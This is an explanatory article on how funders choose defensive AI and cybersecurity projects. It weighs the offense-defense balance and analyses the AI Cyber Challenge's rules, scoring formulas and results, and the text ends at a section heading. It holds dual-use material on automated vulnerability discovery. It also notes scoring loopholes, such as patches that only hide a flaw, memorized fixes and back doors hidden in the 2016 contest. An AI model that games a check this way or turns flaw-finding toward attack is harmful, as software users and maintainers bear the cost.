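# How funders choose projects for defensive AI and security technology programs

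## What it means to fund defense

Governments, philanthropies and AI companies run programs that pay for technology meant to protect people from attack. Some of the money goes to computer security, such as software that finds and repairs flaws in other software, and some goes to vaccines, air filtration and other protection against disease. The US defense research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize contest. The British research funder ARIA set up the Safeguarded AI grant program, and several philanthropic funds describe their aim as "defensive acceleration".

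One argument for such programs is that companies left to themselves spend too little on security. As Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a firm that loses its customers' data rarely pays for the harm to those customers. A small security budget can therefore be rational for the firm even when it is bad for everyone else.

Choosing defensive projects is harder than choosing most research projects for two reasons. Attackers can also use most security technology, and a project's effect appears years after the award, when the software, the attackers and the AI systems on both sides have changed. Funders have to decide when people could influence a technology most. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* notes that those with a stake in the technology are rarely aware of it then, an old problem in technology policy called the Collingridge dilemma.

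### The basic terms

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend, in a given field at a given time. It can be expressed as a ratio of costs. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes an example in which a state must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, so the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that a fixed ratio assumes too much, because doubling both budgets can change who wins. For example, a wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because attackers can go through the gap in the half-wall.

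A dual-use technology can serve both attack and defense. For example, a program that searches code for flaws can help a maintainer repair them or an intruder exploit them. According to Murphy and Stone, AI has made this problem more acute because developers train models to read and write code, which customers pay for, and the same skills carry over to finding and exploiting flaws.

Differential technological development means influencing the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002), arguing that bans on commercially attractive technologies tend to be evaded, while their timing is easier to change. In biology, for example, he suggested speeding up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues recommend the approach to government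 and philanthropic funders in *Differential technology development* (2022). They say it requires being able to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives, and they find that both are sometimes possible.

Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, introduced defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and restated it in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He wants to speed up technologies that protect people and also spread power. A scheme in which everyone wears a monitoring device that uploads video around the clock might prevent many attacks, but Buterin rejects it because it gives control to whoever runs it. A cheap air tester that detects a new virus, with open designs that anyone can build from, meets both requirements.

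Critics doubt that a technology can be defensive in itself. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on the military literature to argue that strategy and politics determine a technology's effect, and that anti-missile systems can be badly destabilizing. It still calls some defensive acceleration very promising, above all in biotechnology. *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises a different objection, using the example of research that makes AI models harder to manipulate. This research protects the public from criminals, but it would equally protect a dictator's censorship system from the dictator's subjects. Neither objection rules out funding defense, but a funder has to specify who is defending what, and against whom, for the term "defensive" to be informative.

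### What a funder must judge, and when

With a research grant, the funder makes nearly all of its judgments at the start. It reads a proposal and decides whether the problem matters, the method will work, the team is able and the budget is reasonable. It can assess the result afterwards, but by then it has paid out the money. It can still decide whether to fund the same people again or, if it pays the grant in stages, whether to stop payments early.

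A funder that offers a prize pays only for success and leaves the method and the cost to the contestants, an advantage that Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) stresses. The funder's difficult decisions are then about the rules. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Prize Competitions* advises setting a clearly defined goal within contestants' reach. Its example is the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10 million to the first privately funded team to fly a reusable crewed spacecraft to 100 kilometers twice within two weeks, a result anyone could check. The goal of "safer software" has no such clear endpoint, so the organizer of a security prize must build a test that stands in for it, and contestants will work toward the test. Renaissance Philanthropy recommends a grant or a contract when only a few teams could solve the problem.

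Retroactive funding goes further and drops the test. The funder looks at finished work and pays for the good it has already done, so builders carry the risk until then. According to *d/acc Market Map* (Owocki, 2026), Optimism, a blockchain network, has paid out more than 60 million of its own tokens this way over seven rounds. Somebody still has to decide what counted as good. Buterin notes that Optimism leaves this decision to a small group of appointed judges, which gives an edge to people who know them.

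An equity investor buys a share in a company and judges founders and markets. Entrepreneur First, a start-up investor with offices in London and San Francisco, ran a defensive acceleration program on these terms in 2024. It paid people's living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for a co-founder and an idea, in exchange for an option to invest $250,000, according to 80,000 Hours, whose podcast advertised the program. There was no product to assess at that stage. Later, the company's value is a very clear measure, but only of revenue and prospects. A security firm that sells to anyone who pays may well be worth more than one that sells only to hospitals. Equity also cannot fund work that nobody can sell. Buterin expects this to include a good deal of d/acc, because many business models depend on the central control that d/acc tries to avoid.

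Subsidized access means giving selected defenders an AI system free, at a discount, or earlier than others. The technology already exists, so the funder can measure what it does before providing it. The funder still has to judge whether a recipient, such as a hospital network or a volunteer software project, needs the help, has staff to use the system, and can keep unauthorized people from using it. Usage records show what recipients did with the system, but not what they would have done without the subsidy.

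### Explicit offense-defense reasoning

Suppose an applicant asks for money to build a scanner, a program that reads source code and lists likely flaws. The applicant promises that "this project will make software safer". That may be true, but it leaves out most of what the funder needs to know.

Explicit offense-defense reasoning is a stated comparison of how much a project would help defenders and how much it would help attackers, relative to what would happen without the funding. For the scanner, the comparison might consist of three estimates. Maintainers would find and fix thirty flaws a year instead of ten. Attackers who obtain the scanner would also find thirty a year instead of ten. Without the grant, a company would release a similar tool in about a year. Any of these estimates could be wrong, but stating them lets a reviewer dispute each one.

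A small model by Garfinkel and Dafoe shows why the comparison matters. It estimates how many zero-days an attacker will have, meaning vulnerabilities that the attacker knows about and the software's maintainers do not. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and repairs D. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker can expect A × (N − D) / N zero-days, as long as neither side has found everything. The table applies this formula to the invented scanner and a system with 100 flaws.

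| Situation | Attacker finds | Defender fixes | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scanner | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Both sides have the scanner | 30 | 30 | 21 |
| Both have it, but defenders fix no more than before | 30 | 10 | 27 |
| Only defenders have it | 10 | 30 | 7 |
| Both have a far better scanner | 95 | 95 | about 5 |

In the second row, the applicant has kept the promise, and defenders repair three times as many flaws. Attackers still hold more than twice as many zero-days as before, because at low levels of effort the two sides mostly find different flaws. If both sides make equal effort, the attacker's stock peaks when each finds fifty flaws and drops below the original nine only when each finds more than ninety. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. In the model, an equal advance can favor either side, depending on where the two started, which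 is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's remark that advances that help offense and defense equally are neutral for security.

The model is crude, as its authors acknowledge. It assumes that no new flaws appear and that the two sides discover flaws independently. Two people who run the same scanner on the same code will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender, so Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated discovery ambiguous. The third row points to a problem that favors the attacker, since a flaw stays open until someone repairs it. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release.

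How much good or harm a grant does then depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. If a similar tool is coming in a year anyway, the grant mainly affects that one year. By the table's numbers, the grant prevents two zero-days if only defenders get the scanner and adds twelve if everyone does. A funder who looked only at the thirty repaired flaws would miss both effects.

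Researchers who automate attacks often don't make this comparison. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that their main stated motive is to prepare defenders, and that they often describe their prototypes as still too weak for real criminals to use. That reassurance undermines the motive, because a tool too weak to break into real systems teaches defenders little about protecting them. Further funding is also meant to make the tool stronger.

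*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the harm of a philanthropic program to improve science as a whole, which could start a dangerous period sooner, against the chance that better science lowers the risk in each year of that period. Its author expected the second effect to be important but found, to his surprise, that it probably made little difference to the numbers.

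### Where the reasoning can enter a program

By choosing the field, a funder can settle much of the comparison before anyone applies. The scanner belongs to vulnerability discovery, where almost every advance also helps attackers. The same money could fund tools that install security fixes faster, which are of little use to an intruder, or formal verification, which uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that software meets a stated specification. Who will adopt the result also matters. Murphy and Stone observe that companies like Google can quickly turn verification research into internal projects, while most firms run old software with few security staff. If this kind of reasoning is recorded anywhere, it is in the documents that set up a program, so a list of winners may never mention attackers even if the funder chose the field with them in mind.

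Proposals in the same field can differ in how much they help attackers, and a scoring sheet with one line for "impact on security" would miss those differences. One scanner might provide a proof of vulnerability for each flaw, which is an input that makes the program fail and so proves the flaw is real. Another might also provide a tested repair. The repair is much more useful to a maintainer than to an attacker, though publishing it also shows attackers where to look on machines that haven't been updated. A scanner that works only on source code gives companies with secret code an advantage over attackers, but open-source projects get no such advantage because attackers can read their code too.

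The conditions a funder places on winners determine who has the tool, and that accounts for the whole difference between 21 zero-days and 7 in the table. The funder could require the scanner's builders to give it to maintainers a year before release, or to report every flaw privately before publishing anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists choices about access to AI models among the factors that will shape the balance in cybersecurity, and mentions limiting some products to vetted organizations. Such limits are in tension with d/acc, because Buterin wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge, and a list of approved users comes close to assuming that. A fund that follows him would have reason to publish the scanner immediately and to look for projects where publication does little harm.

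A funder's last chance to make the comparison is when it evaluates the project afterwards. The scanner's builders will report how many flaws it found, which is the easiest number to collect, but the funder needs to know how many of those flaws maintainers repaired, how many they would have found anyway, and whether intruders used the scanner. The answer can also depend on how success is defined. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked and defended computers in a live contest, and the difference between defenders' and attackers' success rates was no longer statistically significant once a defense counted only if it also kept the service running. Counting attacks is not enough either, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, a rise may mean that attackers have better tools or that defenders have become better at noticing attacks.

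## How the AI Cyber Challenge chose and scored its teams

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest to build cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA announced it on August 9, 2023 and named the winners in August 2025. The contest gave money to the small companies with the best proposals, the top seven teams in a semifinal, and the top three in a final. Government reviewers judged the proposals, and a published formula determined the semifinal and final rankings.

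### The reason for the contest and the money

According to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024), attackers have more and more code to target because software runs everything from financial systems to public utilities. DARPA held the contest because it believed that recent AI could help protect this software. The contest concentrated on open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Such software makes up most of the code on US critical infrastructure, according to the rules, and volunteers often write it. Andrew Carney, who managed the program, said in a DARPA statement (2025) that the agency wanted systems that "can give software defenders an edge".

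DARPA offered a prize for these systems instead of hiring contractors to build them. DARPA's Rob McHenry said this was because prizes attract groups that are not traditional defense contractors, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet.

FedScoop reported that the White House first announced $18.5 million in prizes plus $7 million for small businesses. The later rules raised the total to $29.5 million. Up to seven small businesses would receive $1 million each, up to seven semifinal winners $2 million each, and the top three finalists $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Under this plan, DARPA would pay out $21 million, or 71% of the money, before the final. It awarded the small-business money based on proposals, so about a quarter of the budget worked like a grant program.

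Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for using their AI models in the final, or $50,000 per team. ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, joined the challenge in March 2024, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, and the final's test software included medical programs.

### The small-business prizes

DARPA originally meant to support small companies through an existing federal research program. In December 2023 it replaced that plan with a competition between written proposals. Applicants had until January 15, 2024 to submit a one-page abstract and a paper of at most twenty pages, and a panel of government experts ranked them by these weights:

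| Part of the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Justification of feasibility | 35% |
| Technical approach | 35% |
| Open-source strategy | 10% |
| Abstract | 10% |
| Quality and completeness | 10% |

Feasibility meant evidence that the concept could work, such as past projects or research results. The technical approach covered the project's objectives, metrics, risks and plan. These two criteria, which assessed whether the team could build what it described, made up 70% of the score.

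None of the weighted items covered who would use the finished system or whether a volunteer maintainer could afford to run it. Applicants didn't have to estimate how much the system would help an attacker, or explain what they would have built without the $1 million. The closest item was the open-source strategy, for which applicants had to choose a license, list any parts they would keep private, and describe the strategy's risks and how they would reduce them. A careful applicant could have discussed misuse there, but the rules didn't require it, and the whole item counted for no more than the one-page abstract.

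Such narrow criteria are defensible. DARPA had already set the field and the goal for everyone, so the panel only had to judge which teams were most likely to reach that goal, and the semifinal would test its judgment within months.

DARPA listed seven award winners: Shellphish, Trail of Bits, Zellic, Lacrosse, 42-b3yond-6ug, Versatil and Panacea. Four of them (Shellphish, Trail of Bits, Lacrosse and 42-b3yond-6ug) reached the final, compared with three of the other entrants, who numbered about 35. Two of those three, Team Atlanta and Theori, finished first and third. The panel may have been good at spotting strong teams, but the award winners also had an extra $1 million to spend on their systems, and the two effects can't be separated using the contest results.

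Teams that received the small-business money also didn't have to publish their code. That requirement applied only once a team won a semifinal prize, so Zellic, Versatil and Panacea could keep the $1 million without publishing theirs.

### The draft rules and Trail of Bits' objections

In December 2023 DARPA published a draft of the semifinal's scoring and invited comments of up to 400 words. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023), already favored repairing flaws over finding them. In its example, a system that found every flaw and repaired none would get at most 16.6 out of 50 points, and a system that found and repaired a quarter of the flaws would score higher.

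Trail of Bits, a New York security company, responded with four objections in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format*. The company was preparing its own entry, so it had a stake in the rules, but most of its objections concern whether a winning system would be useful outside the contest.

Trail of Bits objected first to the use of old flaws. DARPA's sample challenge reintroduced a Linux vulnerability that had been public since 2021. Commercial language models had almost certainly seen such flaws in their training data, often with a blog post explaining the fix. A system built on those models could score well by reproducing a memorized answer, then do poorly on new code. Trail of Bits recommended excluding any flaw disclosed before the models were trained.

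Trail of Bits also expected that teams would know in advance which software the challenges would use. Teams could then study those projects for months and tune their tools to them, and the tools would need a lot of manual work to run on anything else. The company wanted at least 65% of the challenges to come from projects kept secret until each round.

It also objected that the scoring system might reject a correct finding because of its label. For each flaw, a system had to name the sanitizer that would detect it. A sanitizer is a tool that watches a running program for a certain type of error. But one flaw can fit several categories in the standard catalog. For example, the entries for writing outside a block of memory, reading outside it, and misusing a memory buffer in general can all describe the same mistake.

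The draft didn't measure speed or memory use. A repair could fix the flaw and pass every test but slow the program so much that no maintainer would accept it.

DARPA changed some of this within months. In its *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), it promised that fewer than a third of the planted flaws would derive from existing ones. It also dropped a small bonus for tidy code so that teams would concentrate on finding and repairing flaws. It kept label matching and told teams that Linux and Jenkins, a widely used automation server, would appear. For the final, DARPA kept all the software secret until the round began, and a crash could count even if no sanitizer had caused it. The speed of a repaired program never affected the score. DARPA considered recognizing repairs in the final that barely slowed a program, but without awarding points or money.

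### From 42 teams to seven

The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas. Every team's system received the same modified copies of real open-source projects, written in the programming languages C and Java, with flaws planted in recent changes to the code. The score had three parts:

Team Score = DM × AM × f(D, R)

Here D is the number of flaws the system found, R is the number it repaired, and f is α × log₁₀(1 + D/α) + β × R, where α and β are constants that DARPA set before the event. Because of the logarithm, each additional flaw found adds less to f than the one before, while each repair adds the same amount.

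The diversity multiplier (DM), which ranged from 1 to 2, rewarded systems that handled many types of flaw. In a contest with seven types, finding and repairing all seven would double a system's score, finding all seven but repairing none would multiply it by 1.5, and finding and repairing only one would multiply it by 1.33. The accuracy multiplier (AM) fell as rejected submissions accumulated, which discouraged guessing. If two teams tied for a place in the final, the one with more successful repairs advanced.

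Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final. Together, the semifinal systems found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15. One team also found a previously unknown bug in SQLite, a database program used in billions of devices.

The semifinal also exposed two faults in the contest itself, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include members of the winning team and of the company that organized the contest. One was that a system could earn points for a repair only after it had found and proved the same flaw itself. This penalized systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. It also worked against DARPA's emphasis on repair, since a maintainer often learns of a flaw from someone else's report and needs only the fix.

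The organizers dropped this requirement for the final. A system could submit a repair with no proof, and the organizers tested it against every proof that any team had submitted for that flaw, plus their own. A repair therefore had to block all the known ways of triggering a flaw, including ones the team behind it had never seen. Three of the seven finalists submitted repairs without proof, but they limited the number or held them back until late in the challenge. All seven still based most of their repairs on flaws they had proved themselves, so in practice the higher score for repairs also rewarded strong discovery tools.

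The other fault was practical. Organizers had to do a great deal of engineering to turn each software project into a challenge. For the final they used OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that already has automated tests for many open-source projects. The final then had 48 scored challenges from 24 code collections, where the semifinal guide had allowed for at most seven projects. These are the main changes between the two rounds:

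| | Semifinal (2024) | Final (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Only for flaws the team had proved | With or without a proof |
| Second proof of the same flaw | Lowered accuracy | No effect on accuracy |
| Choice of software | Linux and Jenkins named in advance | Secret until the round began |
| Teams' own AI models | Banned | Allowed if published and reproducible |
| Speed of the answer | Last tie-breaker | Up to half the points for each item |
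| Variety of flaws | Multiplier of up to 2 | No multiplier |

The organizers also ran three unscored rounds before the final so that both they and the teams could find problems in their own systems.

### How the final scored a team

The scored round began on June 26, 2025, and the systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Some challenges covered a whole code base, as if developers were about to release a new version. Others covered one proposed change, and only flaws that the change introduced or exposed counted.

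Each challenge came with harnesses, small programs that feed input into one part of the software. A flaw counted only if some input to a harness made the software fail. This let DARPA test automatically whether a flaw was real, but it excluded any weakness that no harness could reach.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines the score for one challenge as follows, and a team's total is the sum over all challenges:

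Challenge Score = AM × (VDS + PRS + SAS + BDL)

- VDS, the vulnerability discovery score, gives up to 2 points for each flaw the system proves.
- PRS, the program repair score, gives up to 6 points for each successful patch, meaning a change to the code that removes at least one flaw and passes all the functionality tests.
- SAS, the alert assessment score, gives up to 1 point for judging an alert correctly. The organizers sent some systems' tasks with automated warnings about possible flaws, and a few of the warnings were false.
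- BDL, the bundle score, gives up to 7 points for correctly linking a proof, a patch and an alert that concern the same flaw.
- AM is the accuracy multiplier, which lowers the whole score for the challenge if many submissions were wrong.

Proofs, patches and judgments of alerts lose value with time. The guide multiplies their points by

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time),

which is 1 at the start of the challenge and falls steadily to 0.5 at the deadline. For an alert, the clock starts when the organizers send it.

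A bundle that links a proof and a patch earns half the combined points of the two. Linking an alert adds at most 3 more points. If a link is wrong, the team loses the points the bundle would have earned, so a bundle is the only item that can have a negative score.

The accuracy multiplier depends on r, the share of submissions that were right:

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

A second proof of the same flaw doesn't count against r. Neither does a patch that breaks one of the functionality tests, because real developers routinely submit a fix, see a test fail, and try again. A patch that removes no known flaw does count against r, as does a patch for a flaw that another patch already covers.

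### An example

Suppose a challenge lasts 12 hours and a system makes five submissions.

1. After 3 hours it proves a flaw. Nine of the 12 hours remain, so τ = 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875, and the proof earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points.
2. After 5 hours it submits a patch that removes no flaw. This earns nothing and counts as wrong.
3. After 6 hours it submits a patch that works. Now τ = 0.5 + 6/24 = 0.75, and the patch earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points.
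4. The organizers send an alert after 4 hours, and the system correctly calls it false after 8. Half of the alert's own 8-hour window remains, so τ = 0.75 and the answer earns 0.75 points.
5. The system links its proof to the working patch. The bundle earns half of 1.75 + 4.5, which is 3.125 points.

The points add up to 10.125. Four of the five submissions were right, so r = 0.8 and AM = 1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.9984. The challenge score is 10.125 × 0.9984, or about 10.11, so the useless patch lowered it by less than 0.02 points.

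As a team makes more mistakes, its score changes slowly at first and then quickly. The table varies only the number of useless patches.

| Useless patches | Share right (r) | Multiplier (AM) | Challenge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.998 | 10.11 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.938 | 9.49 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.684 | 6.92 |
| 36 | 0.10 | 0.344 | 3.48 |

A wrong link lowers the score much more. Suppose the system made only the one useless patch, but its working patch fixed a different flaw from the one it had proved. The working patch would still earn its 4.5 points, but the bundle would subtract 3.125 points instead of adding them and would count as a second wrong submission. The challenge score would fall from 10.11 to about 3.78.

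The multiplier therefore leaves room for experiments but heavily penalizes floods of invalid submissions. A system that is wrong half the time loses only 6% of its score. In the final, though, the penalty decided second place. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but it lost 16.3 of them through bursts of invalid submissions and finished 8.7 points behind. The difference in prize money was $1.5 million.

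### What the weights reward

A successful patch earns three times as much as a proof submitted at the same time. Even a patch submitted at the deadline earns 3 points, more than the 2 points for an immediate proof. A system that immediately proves a flaw, patches it and links the proof to the patch earns 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points, compared with 2 for the proof alone.

This preference follows from DARPA's aim for the scoring. The final's guide says the systems should benefit the maintainers of open-source projects and their contributors. Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the organizers' documents, explain each weight by how much of a developer's time the submission saves or wastes. A patch saves the most work because it solves the problem, a proof saves less because it only shows that the problem exists, and judging an alert saves less still. A correct bundle spares the maintainer from matching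 reports to fixes, while a wrong one sends the maintainer looking in the wrong place.

Other rules served the same aim. When a system submitted overlapping patches, the organizers scored the smallest and most specific set that removed the most flaws, to spare reviewers from reading several versions of the same fix. DARPA also threatened to disqualify teams for repairs that only hide a flaw. Its example was a program that releases the same piece of memory twice, a common and dangerous bug. Deleting every instruction that releases memory would stop this, but the program would then never free any memory.

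The weights had a limited effect on where the points came from. When the component scores that Zhang and colleagues report are added up for all seven finalists, patches account for about 42% of the points before penalties and proofs for about 29%. Proofs had such a large share because the systems proved more flaws than they repaired.

Saving developers' time also does not necessarily make software safer. The formula gives the same 6 points for repairing a flaw that criminals would exploit within a week as for one they would never notice. DARPA chose flat scoring in the semifinal to keep the formula neutral between approaches, and kept it in the final for every flaw tested. A patch earns no more if a maintainer would accept it. The 2023 draft included acceptability among its goals, but DARPA admitted that nobody had a good way to measure it, and before the semifinal it removed the bonus for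 tidy code that had served as a substitute.

### Conditions on entrants

The most important condition was that a team that took a semifinal prize and a place in the final had to release both of its systems as open source within two weeks of the final. If it failed to, DARPA could release the code itself. The requirement included any AI models the team had made for its system, but not software it had owned before the contest's kickoff in March 2024 or outside commercial products the system relied on. The second exemption mattered because the finalists spent about 94% of their model budgets on commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone can download the published systems, but running them as built means paying for such models. Zhang and colleagues add that the systems ran on large cloud clusters and cost hundreds of dollars per challenge, while a small volunteer project needs something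 cheap that works on one machine.

DARPA's stated reason for publication was that it would benefit the security and software-development communities. The rules did not give maintainers early access to the systems. This corresponds to the rows of the scanner example in which both sides have the tool.

DARPA published the programs that found the flaws, but it was more cautious about releasing details of the flaws themselves. It promised to report any zero-day found during the contest according to the Linux Foundation's guidelines for responsible disclosure. After the final, the organizers contacted the affected projects privately and kept the details secret until a fix was out or 90 days had passed. They never added the planted flaws to the public versions of the software.

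A second condition required a winning system to outperform what the rules call "current state-of-the-art, publicly available technology" for finding and repairing flaws. It applied to prizes in both the semifinal and the final. This rule comes closest to testing whether the contest produced something that wouldn't have existed otherwise, because it denies money to a team that merely repackages existing tools. But it compares a system with the tools of the day, not with what companies and researchers would have built by August 2025 if DARPA had never held the contest. Because AI moves so fast, those could be very different. The rules also don't name the baseline tools. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future organizers build baseline systems and run them alongside the teams' entries for comparison.

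The rules also require entrants to develop their cyber reasoning systems (CRSs) to find and repair vulnerabilities in the challenges, with a condition: "If the CRS has other missions, please obtain prior written clearance". This condition appears in a list of grounds for disqualification, next to sabotage and attacks on other competitors. A team that planned to sell its system as a tool for breaking into computers would presumably have needed clearance. But the rules don't define "other missions", explain how DARPA would decide, or require any comparison of how much the other mission would help attackers with how much the system would help defenders. Once the code was public under an open-source license, anyone could use it for any purpose, so the condition could no longer restrain anyone.

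To enter, a team needed at least one US citizen or permanent resident, but its other members could be of any nationality. Government bodies could not compete, and neither could the companies that supplied the AI models.

### Comparison with the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA had run a similar contest before. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, seven automated systems defended their own copies of the same programs and attacked each other's over 96 rounds. Price, Zhivich and colleagues describe its scoring in *House Rules* (2018), an article that DARPA cited as a source of lessons when it designed the newer contest. The score multiplied three numbers:

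Score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability was scored from 0 to 1 and measured whether a repaired program still worked and how much it had slowed down. In the 2016 final, security was 2 if no opponent broke into the program that round and 1 if one did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of opponents the system successfully attacked.

The next table compares what different strategies could earn. The figures for the 2016 final assume one opponent that does nothing. Those for the AI Cyber Challenge assume one flaw, instant submissions and no alert. The scales differ, so only the proportions within a column are meaningful.

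| Strategy | Cyber Grand Challenge, qualifying round | Cyber Grand Challenge, final | AI Cyber Challenge, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or prove, and repair | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Repair only | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Attack or prove only | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the 2016 final, a system that only attacked could score as much as one that also repaired its programs, and one that did nothing could score as much as one that only defended. Replacing a program to repair it also took it offline for a round, which reduced its score in that round to zero. Opponents broke into only 20 of the 82 sets of programs, so a team would have done best to leave its software alone until somebody attacked it. Price and colleagues acknowledge that their rules had this effect. The AI Cyber Challenge removed the problem by rewarding each repair directly, whether or not anyone had attacked.

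The two contests also had different standards for proving a vulnerability. In 2016 a system had to take control of specific values inside the crashing program or steal secret data from its memory, which is close to what an intruder does. In the AI Cyber Challenge an input that made the program fail was enough, so teams no longer had to build systems that could turn a crash into a break-in.

Letting teams attack each other had also led to some odd tactics. One team's attacks left an opponent's computer running an endless loop, which could slow down its other programs and lower their scores. Some teams hid back doors in their repaired programs, in case a rival copied them. Another team added a fake flaw that looked easy to exploit but could never be reached on the contest's machines, and several opponents wasted attacks on it. Measuring speed, which Trail of Bits wanted the newer contest to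 do, had caused trouble as well. The organizers had padded their small test programs with unnecessary data and calculations, so that a modest repair wouldn't look like a huge slowdown. Teams could remove the padding to hide the slowdown from crude, general-purpose defenses.

The AI Cyber Challenge checked each patch against a fixed collection of proofs. Its systems did not attack each other, so no opponent studied a patch to look for a way around it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest could let systems attack each other's patches. The 2016 contest allowed this, but Price and colleagues found no case in which a team exploited a flaw that another team's repair had accidentally introduced.

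## What the AI Cyber Challenge's results show

In August 2025, Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* reported that the seven finalists' systems had together found 54 (77%) of the 70 flaws that the organizers planted in the final's software, and patched 43 (61%). The average patch took 45 minutes. In the semifinal a year earlier, the competing systems found 37% of 59 planted flaws and patched 25%, taking an average of two hours per patch. The software, budgets and rules changed between the rounds, so the improvement does not come only from better systems.

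DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63 after a recount, according to a note at the end of its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The numbers of flaws found (54) and patched (43) stayed the same, so the shares rose to 86% found and 68% patched. The announcement describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems identified, but it is a share of all 63. The systems patched about 80% of the 54 flaws they identified.

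The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues, who had the full contest database, count 25 across ten projects, with patches for 12. The totals probably differ because DARPA counted within weeks of the contest, while the flaws were still being checked.

DARPA's cost figure, about $152 per task, is harder to interpret. The agency compares it with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. But Carney counts any correct proof, patch, alert judgment or bundle as a success. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, so $152 each implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues list only about 590 submissions, including incorrect ones, after removing duplicates. DARPA's figure therefore probably includes many repeated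 proofs. One team, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

Dividing the $359,000 by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 per flaw. That overstates what a maintainer would pay, because seven rival systems worked on the same code. Team Atlanta, the winner, spent $103,300 and produced 31 successful patches, or about $3,300 per patch. Neither figure includes the cost of the two years it took to build the systems.

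### What the ranking measured

The table gives the points each team earned, after accuracy penalties, from the scores that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Alerts | Bundles | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
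| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| Share of all points | 29% | 42% | 3% | 26% | 100% |

Bundles, the links between findings about the same flaw, earned almost as many points as discovery but hardly tested a separate skill. Teams got 91 of 99 bundles right, and seven of the eight failures came from bad patches rather than wrong links. All but one of the bundles contained a patch, so about 68% of all points depended on patching. Most patches depended on the system having first proved the flaw.

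A team therefore ranked highly if its system could prove that a flaw existed and then repair it. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for proofs, but it lost most of its patch points to a bug in the software that submitted its patches, and it finished sixth.

Each system also had to keep running for 143 hours. To find out why the scores differed so much, Zhang and colleagues read the code of all seven systems, questioned the teams, and compared their accounts with the contest's logs. They concluded that stability explains most of the gap. Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits largely because its system stayed active through all seven phases of the contest, while those of Trail of Bits and Theori stalled about halfway through. The most likely trigger was a challenge based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Once compiled, the challenge needed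 about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's system stopped permanently when its central scheduler ran out of memory. Team Atlanta's winning system also failed silently on every challenge from one Java project.

These explanations are partly guesswork because teams chose which records to send the organizers, but they still matter to a funder interpreting the result. Maintainers want a tool that doesn't crash, though few will run dozens of large projects at once on a cloud cluster. DARPA's $8.5 million in final prizes rewarded the engineering needed to run reliably at that scale as well as the ability to find and repair flaws, and the final scores do not separate the two.

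### How far simpler tools would have gone

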